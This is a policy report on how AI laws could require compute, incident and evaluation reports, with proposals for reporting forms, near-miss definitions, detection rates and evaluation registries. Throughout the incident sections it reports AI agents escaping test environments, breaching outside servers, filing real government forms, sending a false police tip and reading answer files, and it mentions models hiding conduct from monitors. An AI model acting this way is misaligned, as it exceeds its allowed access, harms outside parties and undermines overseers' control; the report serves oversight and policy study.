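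The report needs two figures for automated research because an AI system that uses few chips can direct experiments that use many more. If a company's AI systems use 1 million chip-hours to plan experiments and write code, and the experiments use another 20 million, reporting only the first figure would leave out most of the computing. IFP suggests comparing the computing used for experiments designed by AI with that used for experiments designed by people. The law would have to define who designed an experiment. One workable test is whether a person approved each experiment before it ran, although a company could get around this by having someone approve hundreds at once.

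Monthly figures, as in the Becker bill, would fluctuate because one large training run can dominate a month. Reporting each month's figure alongside the total for the past year would make the trend easier to see. For individual models, Erben and colleagues propose reports when the developer commits the compute, when training ends and when the model is final. The first report would give the regulator advance notice, and the last would correct the earlier estimate.

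### Is compute still a good proxy for risk?

The main objection to building a mandate around compute is that compute is a weaker indicator of a model's capabilities than it used to be, partly because training methods keep improving. If the compute needed to reach a given capability level fell by two-thirds every year, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2025 would take only about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2027. Erben and colleagues add that longer reasoning when a model is used, synthetic data and models that learn by practising against themselves have weakened the link between the original training run and what a model can do. Capability is also an imperfect guide to risk, since a dangerous ability matters less once people have built defences against it.

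Erben and colleagues still consider compute the best measure available before a model is released. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing the model. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold mostly affects well-funded companies. Developers have tended to use efficiency gains to make better models rather than to train with fewer chips. Training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024.

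That growth creates the opposite problem for a fixed threshold. At four- or five-fold a year, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about 18 months, so a threshold that once covered only the leading models soon covers many ordinary ones. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26, reviewing it twice a year and aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

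Their advice suits a regulator with few staff that wants to see new dangers first. But a higher threshold would exempt older models that may still be dangerous, and would still not cover small models that catch up through better methods. A legislature that wants to cover every model above a certain level of capability would have to lower the threshold as methods improve, and accept many more reports. The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold partly avoids this choice, and the American state laws would benefit from a similar power based on what a model can do. The 2023 order set a much lower threshold for biological models, since even a small one might be dangerous.

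The objection applies less to the other uses of a compute report. If a developer's new model is far more capable than its last one but took the same amount of compute to train, its methods have improved, and a regulator could not tell this from test scores alone. A weaker link between compute and capability is a reason to collect both compute figures and test scores. The breakdown of compute by use doesn't depend on that link. If a company moves a third of its chips from serving customers to automated research, the regulator has a reason to ask what the company is building, even if nobody can yet predict how capable the result will be.

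## Writing the incident report

Incident reports record what models have done, rather than what compute figures and test scores suggest they might do, so the reports can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. A legislature first has to define which events count as incidents, and California's definition left out the best-known AI incident of 2026.

### California's four kinds of incident

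SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, according to the text on CounselStack, a legal database. Each has a condition attached.

| Event | Condition for reporting |
|---|---|
| **Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission** | It "results in death or bodily injury" |
| **A catastrophic risk materializes** | Harm has resulted |
| **The developer loses control of a frontier model** | The loss of control causes "death or bodily injury" |
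| **A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring** | It happens outside a test designed to elicit it, and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

Two of the four incident categories require a death or an injury. The catastrophic-risk category requires actual harm from a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Only the deception category can apply before any harm has occurred. On a strict reading, a developer whose frontier model weights were stolen would not have to report the theft until someone was injured or killed.

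*SB 53* (2025), a September analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes legislators made to satisfy opponents. One change limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

### The Hugging Face case

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a testing environment and accessed the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) says OpenAI had been running a security evaluation with insufficient safeguards. The company later published a technical report and let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate.

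California said that the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far from catastrophic. The remaining category is deception, but a model that escapes through a technical weakness has not necessarily deceived its developer.

New York and Illinois will use essentially the same definition from January. Several companies have had breakouts, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no breakout so far has clearly met this definition, and that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts.

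OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property, and arguably none of these happened. The European Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding.

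OpenAI itself then asked California to strengthen SB 53, saying in August that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The request may not be selfless, since a broader law would also impose costs on OpenAI's competitors, but it makes it harder for other developers to argue that the change is unworkable.

On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave state agencies until mid-November to recommend changes to California's AI laws. One question was whether to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the definition, including those that large developers had recently reported. The recommendations, released on 18 November, call for broader incident reporting, and for containment plans that an outside party has verified, so that a company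 can shut down its models if necessary. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California. Newsom leaves office in January, but his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### What a broader definition should cover

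Legislators could define an incident by its effects or by the model's behavior. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) takes the first approach. Its working definition covers both events that caused real-world harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not.

Federal agencies took the second approach in October, in voluntary guidance for companies that train and test AI agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026; "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these compromise policies, controls or security measures that its operator put in place to limit the task or ensure human oversight. The definition applies whether or not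 the agent affected anyone outside the company.

An incident involving one of Anthropic's models shows how this differs from ordinary hacking. During a test, the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. A definition based on harm would probably exclude this event, yet a model that substitutes a live government website for a broken test page could cause much more harm elsewhere.

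I think a definition based on conduct is a better starting point for AI, because developers can apply it before anyone knows how much harm resulted. But the federal version would have to be more precise to work in a mandate. One company might decide that an unauthorized login is "significant" only if the agent copied data, while another might count every unauthorized login. A law could instead list specific events, such as an agent entering a computer system outside its task, contacting an outsider without instructions, disabling its monitoring, or copying model weights.

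The federal definition also leaves out actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. That makes sense for engineers who study why agents misbehave on their own, but a company whose server the agent broke into suffers the same damage either way. A mandate should cover both kinds of action and have the developer mark which one occurred.

In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered carmakers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles and driver-assistance systems, using a definition that did not depend on who was at fault. A crash could count if the system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a carmaker could not leave one out because the software had handed control back to the driver a second earlier. An AI law could likewise include events in which a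 person approved the agent's last step, or in which the agent had stopped but a program it left behind was still running.

Near misses need their own definition. Under the federal guidance, a near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Suppose an agent finds a password for another company's server and tries to use it ten times, but a firewall blocks every attempt. No harm results, but a regulator that receives reports of all ten attempts learns that the agent keeps trying and that one firewall is preventing a break-in. Hoefer similarly argues that near misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident shows what failed once.

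A reporting mandate can cover near misses and still be workable. In the United States, medical device makers must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends extending AI reporting to near misses. It also recommends explicitly including incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, where several of this year's breakouts occurred.

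The drawback of reporting near misses is volume, because a developer that runs millions of agents might record thousands of blocked actions a day, most of them trivial. Under the federal guidance, each organization should set its own severity scores, and common scores are left for future work. Until a regulator sets a common scale, companies will classify similar events differently, some as near misses and others as routine errors. It would help to start with a narrow category, such as actions that only the last safeguard stopped.

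### Deadlines and stages

California requires developers to report imminent dangers within 24 hours and other incidents within 15 days, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Each deadline suits a different kind of information. Within a day, a developer may know only that an agent is active on someone else's server, which is enough to warn the owner. Working out how the agent got there might take two weeks.

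OpenAI's handling of an incident in Australia shows the danger of delaying a report until the investigation is finished. One of its AI agents breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI told the government a month after discovering the breach, in a message to a general public inbox. It later apologized and accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation.

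A law can prevent this by requiring a short first notice and a full report later. California requires only one report. A developer that later learns more may amend it but does not have to, according to the law's reporting section on CounselStack. The report can contain very little detail, since the state's form must cover only four things: the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

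Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice have to provide much more. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), they must report a timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's role in it, the root cause and the corrective action. They must submit this information over a first report, regular updates and a final report.

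When the deadline starts also matters. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the department in early October, according to Hoefer. The police criticized a delay of roughly two months. But even if the state laws had covered the event, their 72-hour and 15-day deadlines would not have started until late September, because both depend on what the developer has discovered or has reason to believe.

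A shorter deadline would not have helped the police, because most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip. But a form could reveal such delays by requiring three dates: when the event happened, when the developer detected it, and when the developer told the people affected. Only the first date is among the four items California requires, so the state cannot tell from those items whether a report was on time.

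The table shows how these pieces could fit together, with suggested deadlines. The deadlines for the warning, the first notice and the full report run from when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred.

| Stage | Deadline | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 24 hours, if life is in danger or an agent is still active on an outside system | What is happening, which systems it affects and whom to call |
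| **First notice** | 72 hours | The three dates, the model, the people affected and whether the agent has stopped |
| **Full report** | 30 days, with updates until the developer knows the cause | Timeline, cause, harm, the safeguards that failed and the planned fixes |
| **Follow-up** | 90 days after the full report | Whether the developer made the fixes and how it tested them |
| **Near misses** | Every quarter | A short record of each one, using the regulator's severity scale |

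A company can write the full report only if the evidence still exists. An agent's record of its own actions may run to millions of lines, and a company that routinely deletes old logs may have deleted the relevant ones by the time it detects an incident. GovAI would therefore specify which data developers must preserve. In the Philadelphia case, a 30-day deletion rule would have destroyed the July logs before anyone looked for them.

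Longer deadlines reduce the burden on companies, and NHTSA has extended its deadline for first reports on serious crashes. Its 2021 order required a first report within one day and an updated one after ten. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gave companies five days for the first report. A carmaker can establish more facts in five days than in one, but if the crash revealed a software fault, other cars with that software stay on the road in the meantime.

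### Who else may report

Developers are not always the first to know about an incident. When Google's Gemini hacked three companies, an outside laboratory was running the test. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The reporting laws already in force did little to inform the public about the recent incidents. GovAI notes that the public learned of them through independent research and through disclosures by AI developers, government evaluators and the companies that the developers' agents breached.

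In California, members of the public can report a critical safety incident through the same system as developers. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public. The office should not have to investigate every complaint about a chatbot, but it could guarantee a review for certain groups with good evidence, such as the owner of a breached system, a laboratory that tests models for a developer, or a cloud provider.

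A victim may not know whose agent was responsible, because an intrusion by an AI agent can look like one by a human hacker. GovAI recommends more reliable ways of attributing an agent's actions to its developer. The form should also let victims leave the developer's name blank. The regulator can then ask developers to check their logs for activity matching the time and place of the attack.

Reports from outsiders matter even more for models that anyone can download. The developer of such a model usually cannot see how people use it, so it cannot discover or report most incidents. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers, in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. They argue that such models and the agents built on them urgently require independent incident reporting. *An Argument for Hybrid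 AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) had earlier proposed combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public.

### Lessons from crashes and medical devices

Even a complete set of reports can mislead people who compare companies. In the first NHTSA figures, covering July 2021 to mid-May 2022, carmakers reported 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, including 273 by Tesla and 90 by Honda. NHTSA did not collect the miles driven with each system switched on, so these figures cannot show which system had the higher crash rate. If Tesla's drivers used their system for ten times as many miles as Honda's drivers did, Tesla's crash rate was much lower than Honda's.

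The companies also differed in how many crashes they heard about. Tesla's cars automatically send data to the company, so it could learn of a crash within minutes, while a carmaker without such a connection might find out only if a customer complained or a lawyer wrote. NHTSA warned readers about both problems. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has since chosen to publish its mileage, so outsiders can calculate its crash rate. A company with a worse record has no reason to do the same unless the law requires it.

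The 2025 amendment made crash counts harder to compare over time. Companies no longer had to report a crash involving a driver-assistance system merely because the car was towed. For automated vehicles, they could leave out minor crashes with less than $1,000 of property damage. If the totals fall after June 2025, these changes will explain part of the drop, and readers will need a series that applies the new rules to earlier crashes.

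Medical device reporting failed in a different way. The Food and Drug Administration publishes individual reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions in an online database. From the late 1990s it also let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of well-known problems, to save everyone from handling thousands of near-identical reports. These summaries did not appear in the public database.

In 2019 the journalist Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed that manufacturers had reported at least 1.1 million incidents through the summary programme since 2016, out of public view. For surgical staplers in 2016, the public database contained 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions, while the summaries contained nearly 10,000 malfunctions, so a surgeon checking the database would have seen less than 1% of the reported problems. The agency closed the programme in 2019 and released its records,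 which covered 5.7 million incidents over two decades.

Summaries still make sense for minor events. A later programme lets manufacturers combine similar malfunctions in one report, but the report goes into the public database and states how many events it covers. An AI regulator could treat near misses the same way. California's anonymized annual report should at least give the number of events of each kind, so that readers can tell whether a small failure happened once or thousands of times.

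### When equal rates hide unequal records

The two problems with the crash data, missing mileage and uneven detection, will also affect AI incident reports. Suppose Developer A's agents run for 10 million hours in a year and cause 50 incidents, of which its monitoring detects 80%. Developer B's agents run for 5 million hours and cause 100 incidents, of which its monitoring detects 20%. Both companies report every incident they detect.

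| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent-hours** | 10 million | 5 million |
| **Actual incidents** | 50 | 100 |
| **Share detected** | 80% | 20% |
| **Reported incidents** | 40 | 20 |
| **Reported rate per million hours** | 4 | 4 |
| **True rate per million hours** | 5 | 20 |

B's agents cause incidents four times as often as A's, but a reader who sees only the number of reports will think that B is twice as safe. Dividing the number of reports by agent-hours, a measure of exposure, only makes the two look equal, at 4 reported incidents per million hours.

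Worse, B has a reason to keep its monitoring poor. If it improves detection from 20% to 60%, its reported incidents will triple to 60 and its reported rate will rise to 12, even though its agents behave as before. A customer or journalist who compares the rates will conclude that B has become three times as dangerous as A. A mandate to publish incident rates without information about detection therefore rewards companies for monitoring poorly.

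So an incident report needs to state monitoring coverage as well as the exposure measure. The simplest part of coverage is the share of agent-hours that the company monitors. B's monitor might catch 80% of the incidents in the work it covers, just as A's does, but run on only a quarter of its agents' work. If incidents are equally common in the unmonitored work, B would detect only 20% of its incidents (80% of 25%). An auditor could check the share of hours monitored from the company's records.

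The share of incidents a monitor catches in the hours it covers is harder to measure, because nobody has a list of the ones it missed. A company can estimate this share by staging incidents and counting how many the monitor flags. If A stages 200 and its monitor flags 160, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a margin of about 5.5 percentage points either way. A's true incident rate is then probably between 4.7 and 5.4 per million hours. If B's monitor flags only 40 of 200, B's true rate is probably between 16 and 28. These ranges leave out chance variation in the number of incidents, but they are far enough apart to show that B has the higher rate.

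A second method uses two independent searches. Say A's monitor finds 40 incidents, and a separate team that reviews the logs finds 30, of which the monitor also caught 24, or 80%. That catch rate suggests that there were 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 incidents in total. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch.

Both methods are likely to overstate how often incidents are detected. Staged incidents may be easier to spot than real ones, and if the monitor and the review team both miss the subtlest cases, the figures will omit them. This could happen if a model hides its conduct from both. Developers should therefore publish how they tested detection as well as the result, and the regulator should supply some of the staged incidents so that developers cannot choose only easy ones.

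The exposure measure needs a definition too. If one agent starts ten others and they all work for an hour, the developer should count eleven agent-hours. A faster model can take more actions per hour, so the number of actions would be a useful second measure. Developers should also report testing, internal use and customer use separately. An hour spent trying to break into systems for a security test carries a different risk from an hour spent booking flights. If a developer combined the two, it could lower its overall rate by selling more flight-booking.

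Rates will be least useful for the most serious events. If no developer has had more than one serious breakout in a year, the difference between zero and one may be luck, and the regulator will learn more from reading the individual reports than from comparing rates.

### Protection from blame

Incident reporting depends on companies looking for incidents and describing them candidly, which can be expensive. Hoefer points out that a good report may record what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Those details would help other developers prevent the next incident, but also help a plaintiff or prosecutor build a case. Kolt and colleagues therefore propose safe harbours, which would protect companies from legal liability arising from what they report, and GovAI recommends piloting them.

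There is some evidence from aviation that people report more errors when the law protects them. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that shielded air traffic controllers from punishment for errors they reported and kept the reports confidential. Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The same law made reporting compulsory, so the increase was not due to protection alone. But controllers are unlikely to have sent in so many reports if they expected to lose their jobs for it.

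The Danish law protected individual employees, whose position differs from a company's. A controller who reports a mistake mainly fears for her own career, while a developer may decide whether to report by weighing the harm disclosure would do to it against the chance of being found out. Full immunity would also leave victims without compensation and remove one of the developer's main reasons to prevent another incident. Some of the legal danger is also smaller than it looks. Fischer and Presta note that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to show when an agent acted by itself.

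A narrower protection would bring most of the benefit. American law already bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but injured people can still sue and prove the facts with other evidence. An AI law could give a developer's incident report the same status. The state could also waive the penalty for an underlying violation if the company reported it on time and fixed the fault, and restore the penalty if the report proved false or incomplete. Engineers who report honestly should have stronger protection than their employers, since they are often the first to notice a problem and the easiest to blame. California already exempts incident reports from its public records law, which gives companies one less reason to be cautious about what they write.

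Nobody yet knows whether such a rule would make AI developers more candid. A pilot in one state could test this, but only if developers there also reported their monitoring coverage and agent-hours. Without those figures, a rise in reports could equally come from greater candor, closer monitoring, or more incidents.

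## Writing the evaluation report

An evaluation report gives the results of a developer's tests of its model. A large developer has already seen the scores when it publishes the summary that California's SB 53 requires, so it can decide which tests to mention and how to describe them. Drug companies once had the same freedom with their trials, and trial registries exist to limit it.

### Choosing what to publish after seeing the results

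Suppose a model can break into company networks, and its developer tests it for this. Any one version of the test has a 5% chance of missing the ability, perhaps because the developer happened to pick unusually hard networks. If the developer runs 20 versions, the chance of at least one falsely reassuring result is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With 50 versions it is 92%. The developer can then publish a reassuring result, describe that version of the test accurately and never mention the others.

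This calculation assumes that the versions fail independently. Versions that share most of their tasks tend to fail together, which lowers the figure. But even honest engineers can select results, because they naturally look for a fault in the test and run it again after an alarming score, and have less reason to look after a reassuring one.

A drug company usually hopes its trial will find an effect, whereas an AI developer testing for dangerous abilities usually hopes to find nothing. The developer can easily get that result by giving the model one attempt, no tools and a vague prompt. A registry for model evaluations therefore has to record how hard the developer tried to draw out those abilities, as well as which result it planned to report.

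### How a trial registry limits the choice

A sponsor registers its plan at or near the start of a trial, so it has to choose the main outcome, and when researchers will measure it, before seeing any results. "Blood pressure" would be too vague, because researchers who measure it at 4, 8 and 12 weeks, with patients both sitting and standing, could choose from six results. A specific outcome, such as "sitting blood pressure at 12 weeks", leaves only one.

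The sponsor may change the plan later, since recruitment can be slow or a measuring device can prove unreliable. But each version is dated, so readers can see if the sponsor changed it shortly before the results came out. When the trial ends, the sponsor must post results for every planned outcome, favorable or not, though many sponsors post late or not at all.

### What changed when researchers had to register

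Medical journals did much to make registration normal. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors began requiring researchers to register a trial in advance if they wanted to publish it. Registrations then rose dramatically, according to *Comparative Effectiveness Research*, a study of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov. A Japanese registry that opened in June 2005 received 112 registrations that September, the month of the editors' deadline for trials already under way. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* shows the registry then received fewer than 40 a month until May 2008. The spike suggests many researchers were registering ongoing trials to meet the deadline.

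The editors had no legal power, but researchers needed to publish. An AI regulator could use similar leverage by refusing to count an unregistered test as evidence that a model is safe.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examines whether results changed once researchers had to declare their main outcome. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

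| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| **Trials** | 30 | 25 |
| **Registered before publication** | 0 | 25 |
| **Significant benefit on the main outcome** | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| **No significant difference** | 12 | 22 |
| **Significant harm** | 1 | 1 |

Registration is only one possible explanation for the fall from 57% to 8%. Kaplan and Irvin found that 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo, so a switch to comparing new treatments with effective older drugs, which are harder to beat, cannot explain much of the fall. Drug companies helped to fund or supply 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive results more likely. Unpublished failures cannot explain much either, because researchers nearly always publish trials this large.

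Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care improved over these decades, leaving less room for a new treatment to help. The institute also became directly involved in running nearly 80% of the later trials, and it may have chosen questions whose answers were more uncertain.

A change in what the trials measured doesn't account for the fall in the share that found a benefit. According to the study's tables, 16 of the 30 earlier trials measured stand-ins for health, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which are easier to change than the number of deaths. Only four of the later trials did. But among trials that measured deaths, heart attacks or similar events, seven of the 14 earlier ones found a benefit, compared with one of the 21 later ones.

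The main weakness is timing. Every trial published from 2000 onwards was registered before publication and no earlier one was, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around then. Also, 18 of the 25 registered trials started before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so their researchers could not have registered an outcome before starting, although they did declare one before publishing.

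The best evidence that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, they could have presented almost half of these trials as successes. Registration probably explains part of the fall, but nobody knows how much.

Other researchers have checked whether published articles match the registered plan. Mathieu and colleagues compared registered and published main outcomes in 2009, and later studies adopted their procedure. Finding an article's registration can be laborious. For *Transparency of Outcome Reporting and Trial Registration of Randomized Controlled Trials*, researchers who found no registration number in an article emailed its author up to three times and then searched several registries.

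By 2015, 27 studies had compared trials' planned outcomes with their reported ones. In the median study, 31% of trials had a mismatch in a primary outcome, according to a review summarized in *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019). Eight of the studies also examined the direction of the changes and found that they favored significant results in half the trials.

Goldacre and colleagues checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each article with the plan made before the trial began, and counted a changed outcome as correct if the article declared the change. Even so, 58 trials had discrepancies. The articles correctly reported 76% of planned primary outcomes and 55% of secondary ones, and added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new. Many of these discrepancies were probably minor, but 13 trials left out a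 planned primary outcome altogether.

The team sent a correction letter for each of the 58 trials to the five journals, all of which had endorsed the reporting standard that the articles broke. The journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received.

Registering clinical trials made silent changes to the plan detectable but did not stop them, and checking a single trial took between one and seven hours. An AI mandate could make this check much quicker by requiring developers to put the registration number beside every score and list results in the same order as the registered plan.

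### Registering a model evaluation

Advance registration is harder to enforce for AI evaluations than for clinical trials. A developer can run an evaluation 20 times over a weekend and then register the version it likes. A company cannot easily do the same in secret with a clinical trial, because trials need patients.

Requiring registration before the model exists would help. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows that this is practical. It studies how people can get the result they want from a language model by trying different settings. The researchers tested 14 existing models, then registered their data, 11 configurations, exclusion rules and thresholds on 25 March 2026. They later ran the same protocol on six models released after that date, so they could not have known the results when they registered.

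A developer, by contrast, can predict its finished model's scores well from those of near-final versions. An outside body could reduce this problem by keeping some tasks secret until the final run. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends independent collections of secret tasks, partly because public tests stop being informative once models learn to do well on them.

Developers test models constantly during training, and registering every test would be pointless. The duty to register could cover any test that a developer cites to support a judgment about risk. Other tests could still appear in the report, labelled as unregistered.

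*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting template, calls for a public plan even earlier, before anyone builds the test. The plan includes the rules for selecting and excluding tasks, which would stop a developer from quietly removing the tasks its model solved. Preparing this plan is a lot of work for a minor test, but reasonable for one that could delay a release.

The most detailed guide to what the entry should contain is a reporting standard called STREAM. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Under the criteria, a developer should state, among other things, which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether it chose those scores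 before running the test.

Four test settings can change the answer so much that the developer should fix them in advance.

**Prompts.** According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, the model took malicious actions, such as attacking open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled the internet out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. A developer that could choose between these wordings after testing could report a rate of either 12% or 0.4%.

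A model that can search scientific databases or run code can do things that it cannot do from memory alone. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which tools, better prompting and software that helps a model work in steps each improved scores enough to rival those of a much larger model. The entry should list every tool and the limits set on time and computing.

If a model has a 2% chance of breaking into a network on each attempt, it has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and an 87% chance in a hundred. Real attackers can keep trying, so a test with one attempt may greatly understate the danger. The entry should state how many attempts the model gets and whether the developer will count one success as a pass or average over all the attempts.

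Developers should test a model with safeguards on, to show what an ordinary user can get from the product, and with them off, to show what someone could do after getting around them. Outside testers of Claude Fable 5 found that the two are easy to confuse. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model answered any prompt that the safeguards flagged, and the switch appeared only in a separate log. Through the programming interface, the same prompt got a refusal. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how testers had to decide whether to send such prompts to the older model or count them as failures. Developers should not assume which test will produce the higher score. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 did better on two chemical and biological tests with safeguards than without.

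The plan also needs a large enough sample. Suppose a model gives dangerous help once in every 1,000 requests. A developer that makes 300 requests has a 74% chance of seeing no dangerous answers, and it would need about 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* therefore recommends registering the lowest failure rate a test is meant to detect.

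Once testing starts, each change to the plan needs a date, a reason and a note of which results the team had already seen. A developer that doubles the time limit before the first run has probably just improved the test, but readers should be suspicious if it halves the limit after several alarming scores.

Abandoned tests also need an entry, with the number of completed runs, the partial results and the reason for stopping. Anthropic gave some of this information for Claude Haiku 4.5. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), it named a set of tests it had reported for earlier models and said it was withholding the full results because the new model had often recognized the scenarios as tests. Readers learned that the tests existed, but without partial results they couldn't tell whether the discarded scores were good or bad.

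### A sample entry

This entry is for an invented test by an invented developer, Larkfield. It would fit on one page.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Number and date** | 0147, registered 2 March 2027, before the final version of the model existed |
| **Model** | Larkfield 3, the version that customers will use |
| **Question** | Can the model take control of a small company's network without human help? |
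| **Tasks** | 200 simulated networks, drawn at random from 500 held by an outside body |
| **Main outcome** | Share of networks where the model gains administrator control in at least one of 10 attempts of up to 2 hours each |
| **Settings** | Prompt version 3, filed with the regulator; command line and code tools; no live internet; safeguards off |
| **Secondary outcomes** | The same measure with safeguards on; share of networks breached on the first attempt |
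| **Grading** | Automatic check for a file that only an administrator can open; two people review a random 10% of runs |
| **Decision rule** | The model is below the danger line only if the whole 95% confidence interval is under 10%. Otherwise Larkfield applies its stronger protections |
| **If the model recognizes the test** | Report the main outcome with and without the runs where it says so. If it says so in more than 20% of runs, the test cannot show that the model is safe |
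| **Changes** | 9 March: replaced 6 networks with faulty logins; no results seen. 18 March: raised the limit to 4 hours per attempt after 30 networks, of which the model had breached 1; reran all 30 |
| **Results, 6 April** | Main outcome: 14 of 200 networks (7%; interval 4% to 11%). Safeguards on: 2 of 200. First attempt: 3 of 200. The model mentioned a test in 6% of runs; without those runs, it breached 13 networks |
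| **Conclusion** | Not below the danger line; stronger protections applied |
| **Related tests** | 0139, an earlier version, abandoned on 20 February because the model could read the answer file; it had "breached" 11 of 40 networks |

The decision rule matters most here. The model breached 7% of the networks, which is below the 10% line, and a developer that wrote its rule after seeing this result could have called it a pass. But with only 200 networks, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 11%, so the test has not shown that the model is below the line.

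Medical researchers must make the same distinction. *Are potentially clinically meaningful benefits misinterpreted in cardiovascular randomized trials?* examined heart trials that had found no statistically significant benefit. In 30 of the 57 larger trials, the estimate or its confidence interval still included a benefit big enough to matter to patients. Similarly, a developer that reports "no significant evidence of danger" may simply have run too small a test.

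The entry also shows that Larkfield made the test more demanding after seeing some results, and that it dropped the earlier version for a reason an auditor could check. None of this proves that the test was good, because a developer could register simulated networks that no real company would use, follow its plan perfectly and learn very little. Outside experts can criticize a weak plan before the run only if they see it in time, so at least the regulator should receive the entry when the developer files it.

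### What system cards contained in 2026

Leading developers already publish much of this information in system cards. OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra has a dated change log, in which OpenAI reports that it corrected the model's scores on a health test because it had configured the test wrongly. OpenAI also names two older tests that it retired because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them, and states that it ran its tests of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's training) without the safeguards it uses in its products.

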